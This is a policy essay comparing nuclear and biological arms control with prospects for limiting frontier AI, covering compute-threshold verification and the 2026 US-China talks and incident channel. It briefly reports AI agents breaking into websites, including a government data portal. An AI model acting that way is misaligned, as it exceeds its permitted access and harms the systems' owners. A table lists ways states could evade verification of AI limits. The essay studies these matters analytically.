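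Sakharov's account suggests that a pledge would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Even so, waiting might have done the United States little harm. The American design of 1950 didn't work. American scientists found a better one in 1951 and tested it in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held back without falling dangerously behind.

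In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Many people feared radioactive fallout, and each government had just finished a large series of tests. They had no treaty and no inspectors. Monitoring stations could detect explosions in the air but had trouble telling small underground ones from earthquakes. American scientists also calculated that a state could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavern.

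The moratorium held for nearly three years. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, which it had secretly prepared to do. It then set off more than 50 explosions in little over two months. The United States answered with underground tests within weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

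The three governments then looked for a rule they could check. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a complete ban, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. That treaty has lasted and greatly reduced fallout, but it hardly slowed the development of weapons, because the laboratories moved their tests underground.

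In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against missiles, because each new interceptor gave the other side a reason to build more missiles. Their treaty allowed two defended sites each, later reduced to one. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences against smaller states.

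The freeze on launchers did much less. Satellite photos showed silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries fitted several to each missile, and their long-range arsenals more than doubled during the 1970s. The freeze also left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. President Nixon could accept this because the United States had more warheads and bombers, but Congress asked for equal numbers in any later treaty. Whichever country a freeze on AI left behind would make the same complaint.

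The Biological Weapons Convention, also opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections. Nixon had given up American biological weapons three years earlier without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought them unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The convention bans the weapons but allows research for medicine and protection.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States never resumed making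 biological weapons, even after it learned of the Soviet programme, because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A government that expects AGI to determine who dominates the world would find it much harder to tolerate cheating.

### Why AI resists arms control

In these cases, the limits that lasted were on things a rival could see from outside. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman discuss. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no inspection can do both, so states accept an arms race instead.

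Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, but a laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a weapon. Close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

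Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone" of arms control, according to the introduction to the collection by Mitre and colleagues. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, and armies and companies use AI throughout their operations, so inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can find. A ban would disrupt little, because no economy depends on superintelligence yet. States could also run their military AI at other sites, so inspectors would learn few secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that a ban would be harder to check if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

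Their argument meets a practical problem when negotiators have to define what a treaty forbids. If it forbids any attempt to build superintelligence, inspectors would have to judge intentions, because a company would probably use the same chips, buildings and methods to build its next commercial model. Inspectors could check a ban on training runs above a certain size much more easily. Katzke and Futerman's proposal to target frontier general-purpose systems is closer to this second kind of ban. But those systems are the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic, so banning them would disrupt a large industry.

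A limit on the size of training runs therefore avoids much of Vaynman and Volpe's problem but requires a far greater sacrifice than Katzke and Futerman imply. Governments might still accept that sacrifice if they feared superintelligence enough. They would also have to avoid repeating the mistake of 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. A limit on training runs could leave a similar gap, because developers can also improve a model by giving it more time to reason or by training it further on good examples.

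Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on identifying signs, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments could pay them more, help with compliance costs and keep non-members out of valuable markets. This could make arms control possible later, but it wouldn't slow the development of military AI by itself. States would also have a strong reason to leave watermarks off the systems they most want to hide.

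### What inspectors could check

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's 2025 law uses to define a frontier model. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.4 × 10²¹ in 100 days. To finish a banned run in that time, a developer would need about 29,000 of these chips and 41 megawatts of power, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. Satellites can find a site that big, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

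| What to check | What it shows | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How much compute a country has | Smuggle chips or under-report factory output |
| Buildings and power use | Where large clusters are | Use many small sites or an ordinary data centre |
| Work on declared chips | Whether a known site is breaking the rules | Train elsewhere or disguise the training |
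| Staff | Plans and secret projects | Use small teams and threaten people who talk |

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the chips' work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. A forbidden run would use about 1.7 per cent of China's expected 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If inspectors could always recognise such a run from one chip, a random sample of 175 would catch it with a probability of

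1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁷⁵ = 95 per cent

This works only if the state has declared all its chips. If smuggled chips make up a fifth of China's compute, they are equivalent to 340,000 H100s, enough for 11 forbidden runs at once. To join a treaty, Beijing would have to list chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law, and it would want a promise that Washington wouldn't punish those companies. Export controls may help the United States keep its lead, but they have also led Chinese companies to hide some of their compute.

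Better training methods will make small sites more dangerous. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models falls about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a developer could match today's 29,000-chip run with about 360 chips and half a megawatt, an amount of power that a large office building can use. A treaty would have to lower its threshold repeatedly or restrict research on better methods, which is even harder to observe. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop superintelligence, would do both. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Inspectors would then have to visit universities and small companies as well as the large AI companies.

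Studies of verification published in 2025 are fairly optimistic. Ben Harack and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could check many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, though some would take years to prepare. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND describe six largely independent methods, which rely on security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, or people, such as protected whistleblowers. If each method missed a violation 40 per cent of the time, and the failures were independent, all six would miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time. The failures wouldn't be independent, though, because a hidden site would defeat every method that needs access to the chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested some of the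 equipment.

Governments can currently monitor each other's AI development with satellites, spies, export records and tests of released models. Nvidia has also built optional software that can estimate where a chip is. But no international inspectorate counts AI chips, and neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its data centres. If the two governments agreed to a halt now, they couldn't verify it by next month, though they could start by limiting the biggest data centres, which are the hardest to hide.

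Katzke and Futerman think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than verification. They are probably right about a first agreement on the largest sites, since neither government has asked for one. But will and verification also affect each other, because a leader who wants to stop can't easily persuade doubtful colleagues without a way to catch a rival who continues.

### From Geneva to Washington

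The United States and China began talking about AI risks under President Biden. After Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, officials from both countries met in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

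Rivalry wasn't the only reason the talks failed. Sullivan also thinks the risk of losing control of AI seemed abstract to Chinese officials, because they expected much less from AGI than Americans did. If so, they would have had little interest in limits on frontier AI even if they had trusted Washington completely. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that they were so unconcerned. He believes China is behind because it lacks compute, not because it has chosen different goals, and he points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely.

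In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but he says it favoured a more laissez-faire approach and wasn't very interested. This had more to do with its general dislike of regulation than with anything China did.

Anthropic's Mythos model brought the American and Chinese governments back to talks in the spring of 2026, but they did not agree to slow down. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This fits Tan's prediction that a scare won't stop a race. Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said at the time that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks on AI governance because they saw a winner-take-all race.

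Remler warned that talks could also become part of the competition. American officials believe that China won concessions by claiming to be behind when it joined the World Trade Organization, and again in talks with the Obama administration on hacking. They could expect China to demand special treatment in an AI agreement too.

### The September refusals

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, soon after Amodei's call to slow frontier AI. Before the meeting Trump signalled that he didn't want to slow down, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, while Xi said the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology "under human control". Xi sounded more cautious, but he didn't offer to slow China's development either. Most ways of keeping AI under human control don't limit model size.

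CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, as Xi left, Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country was at least a year ahead of China, perhaps a year and a half, and that he didn't want to open American AI to a rival while the United States was ahead.

If Trump believed those figures, fear of being overtaken can't explain his refusal. A country with a 12-month lead could stop for six months while its rival carried on at full speed, and still be six months ahead. The more widely accepted estimate of six to eight months would still allow a shorter pause. Trump seems to want to keep the whole lead, whereas Amodei would use part of it to work on safety.

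The stated reasons for refusing a slowdown differ in how much they depend on the rivalry.

| Reason | Who gave it | Would it remain without a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| America would lose its lead | Trump; Mike Johnson, the House Speaker | No |
| American labs must stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models | Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary | No |
| Rules would destroy the technology's potential | Trump | Yes |
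| The American proposals would preserve American dominance | China Daily | No |
| Fears of runaway AI are academic | Chinese officials in 2024 | Yes |

Rivalry accounts for most of these reasons, though politicians may cite it when something else matters more to them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump's view of AI as "almost completely good", which would make him reluctant to regulate it even if China were not a rival. Chinese officials seem less dismissive of the dangers than they were in 2024, judging by the warning about self-improving AI in their safety framework. If so, suspicion of American motives now accounts for more of Beijing's refusal.

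Some Americans want to restrict AI development without waiting for China. In November Alexandr Wang, who had earlier helped to write *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. She didn't make this conditional on Chinese agreement. Such unilateral restraint wouldn't require verifying what other countries do, but it would have to overcome Trump's opposition.

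### A channel for accidents

At the September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, CBS News reports. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

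The channel addresses the danger that one government will mistake an AI accident for an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing might make that mistake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no attack was under way. A telephone line would let Washington explain quickly, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

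The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry left the important details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would be an incident, and who would answer the call. These details matter because governments have reasons to stay silent. Reporting an accident can reveal what a country's most advanced systems can do, and an American official might not want to admit that a company had lost control of one. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, though at a much smaller scale than in a treaty on training runs.

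In a speech in early November, quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices in the next round of the dialogue, which he had worked on with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. The exchanges would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. They could make both countries' models safer without slowing either country down. They could also teach officials on each side how the other tests its models, which inspectors would need to know if the governments ever agreed on firmer limits.

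### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Beijing objected to the rule but didn't cancel the meeting. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to state news agency Xinhua, cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the talks also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

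The next day Bessent announced the understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That was probably why the two governments could agree to it. Neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult, because software that advises an officer can look exactly like software that replaces him. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the understanding depends on each side trusting the other about activities it can't see.

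Trump went further the same day, telling reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when they would be negotiated. At the summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to international bodies and is happy to make a private arrangement with Xi.

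Several things may have moved Trump towards guardrails. KJZZ links the announcement to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His party had also just done badly in the midterm elections, in which voters from both parties opposed unlimited building of data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions on AI. But Trump remained just as keen on speed, and in the same appearance he urged communities to accept data centres and threatened to penalise companies that build them abroad.

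Talks on nuclear weapons show how little such meetings may settle. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to KJZZ, their meeting otherwise produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Washington and Beijing are starting almost from nothing on AI, whereas Washington and Moscow have more than half a century of experience in counting each other's missiles. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

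The two presidents' next chance is the G20 summit near Miami, which Trump will host on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for the two men to meet. On 4 December they were still expected to meet there, for the fourth time since May, according to Amar Ujala's *फ्लोरिडा में जी-20 शिखर सम्मेलन* (2026). They could make the incident channel more useful by agreeing on what counts as an incident and who must report it. Guardrails that slowed development would also need a measurable limit and a way for each side to check it, but neither president has proposed either.
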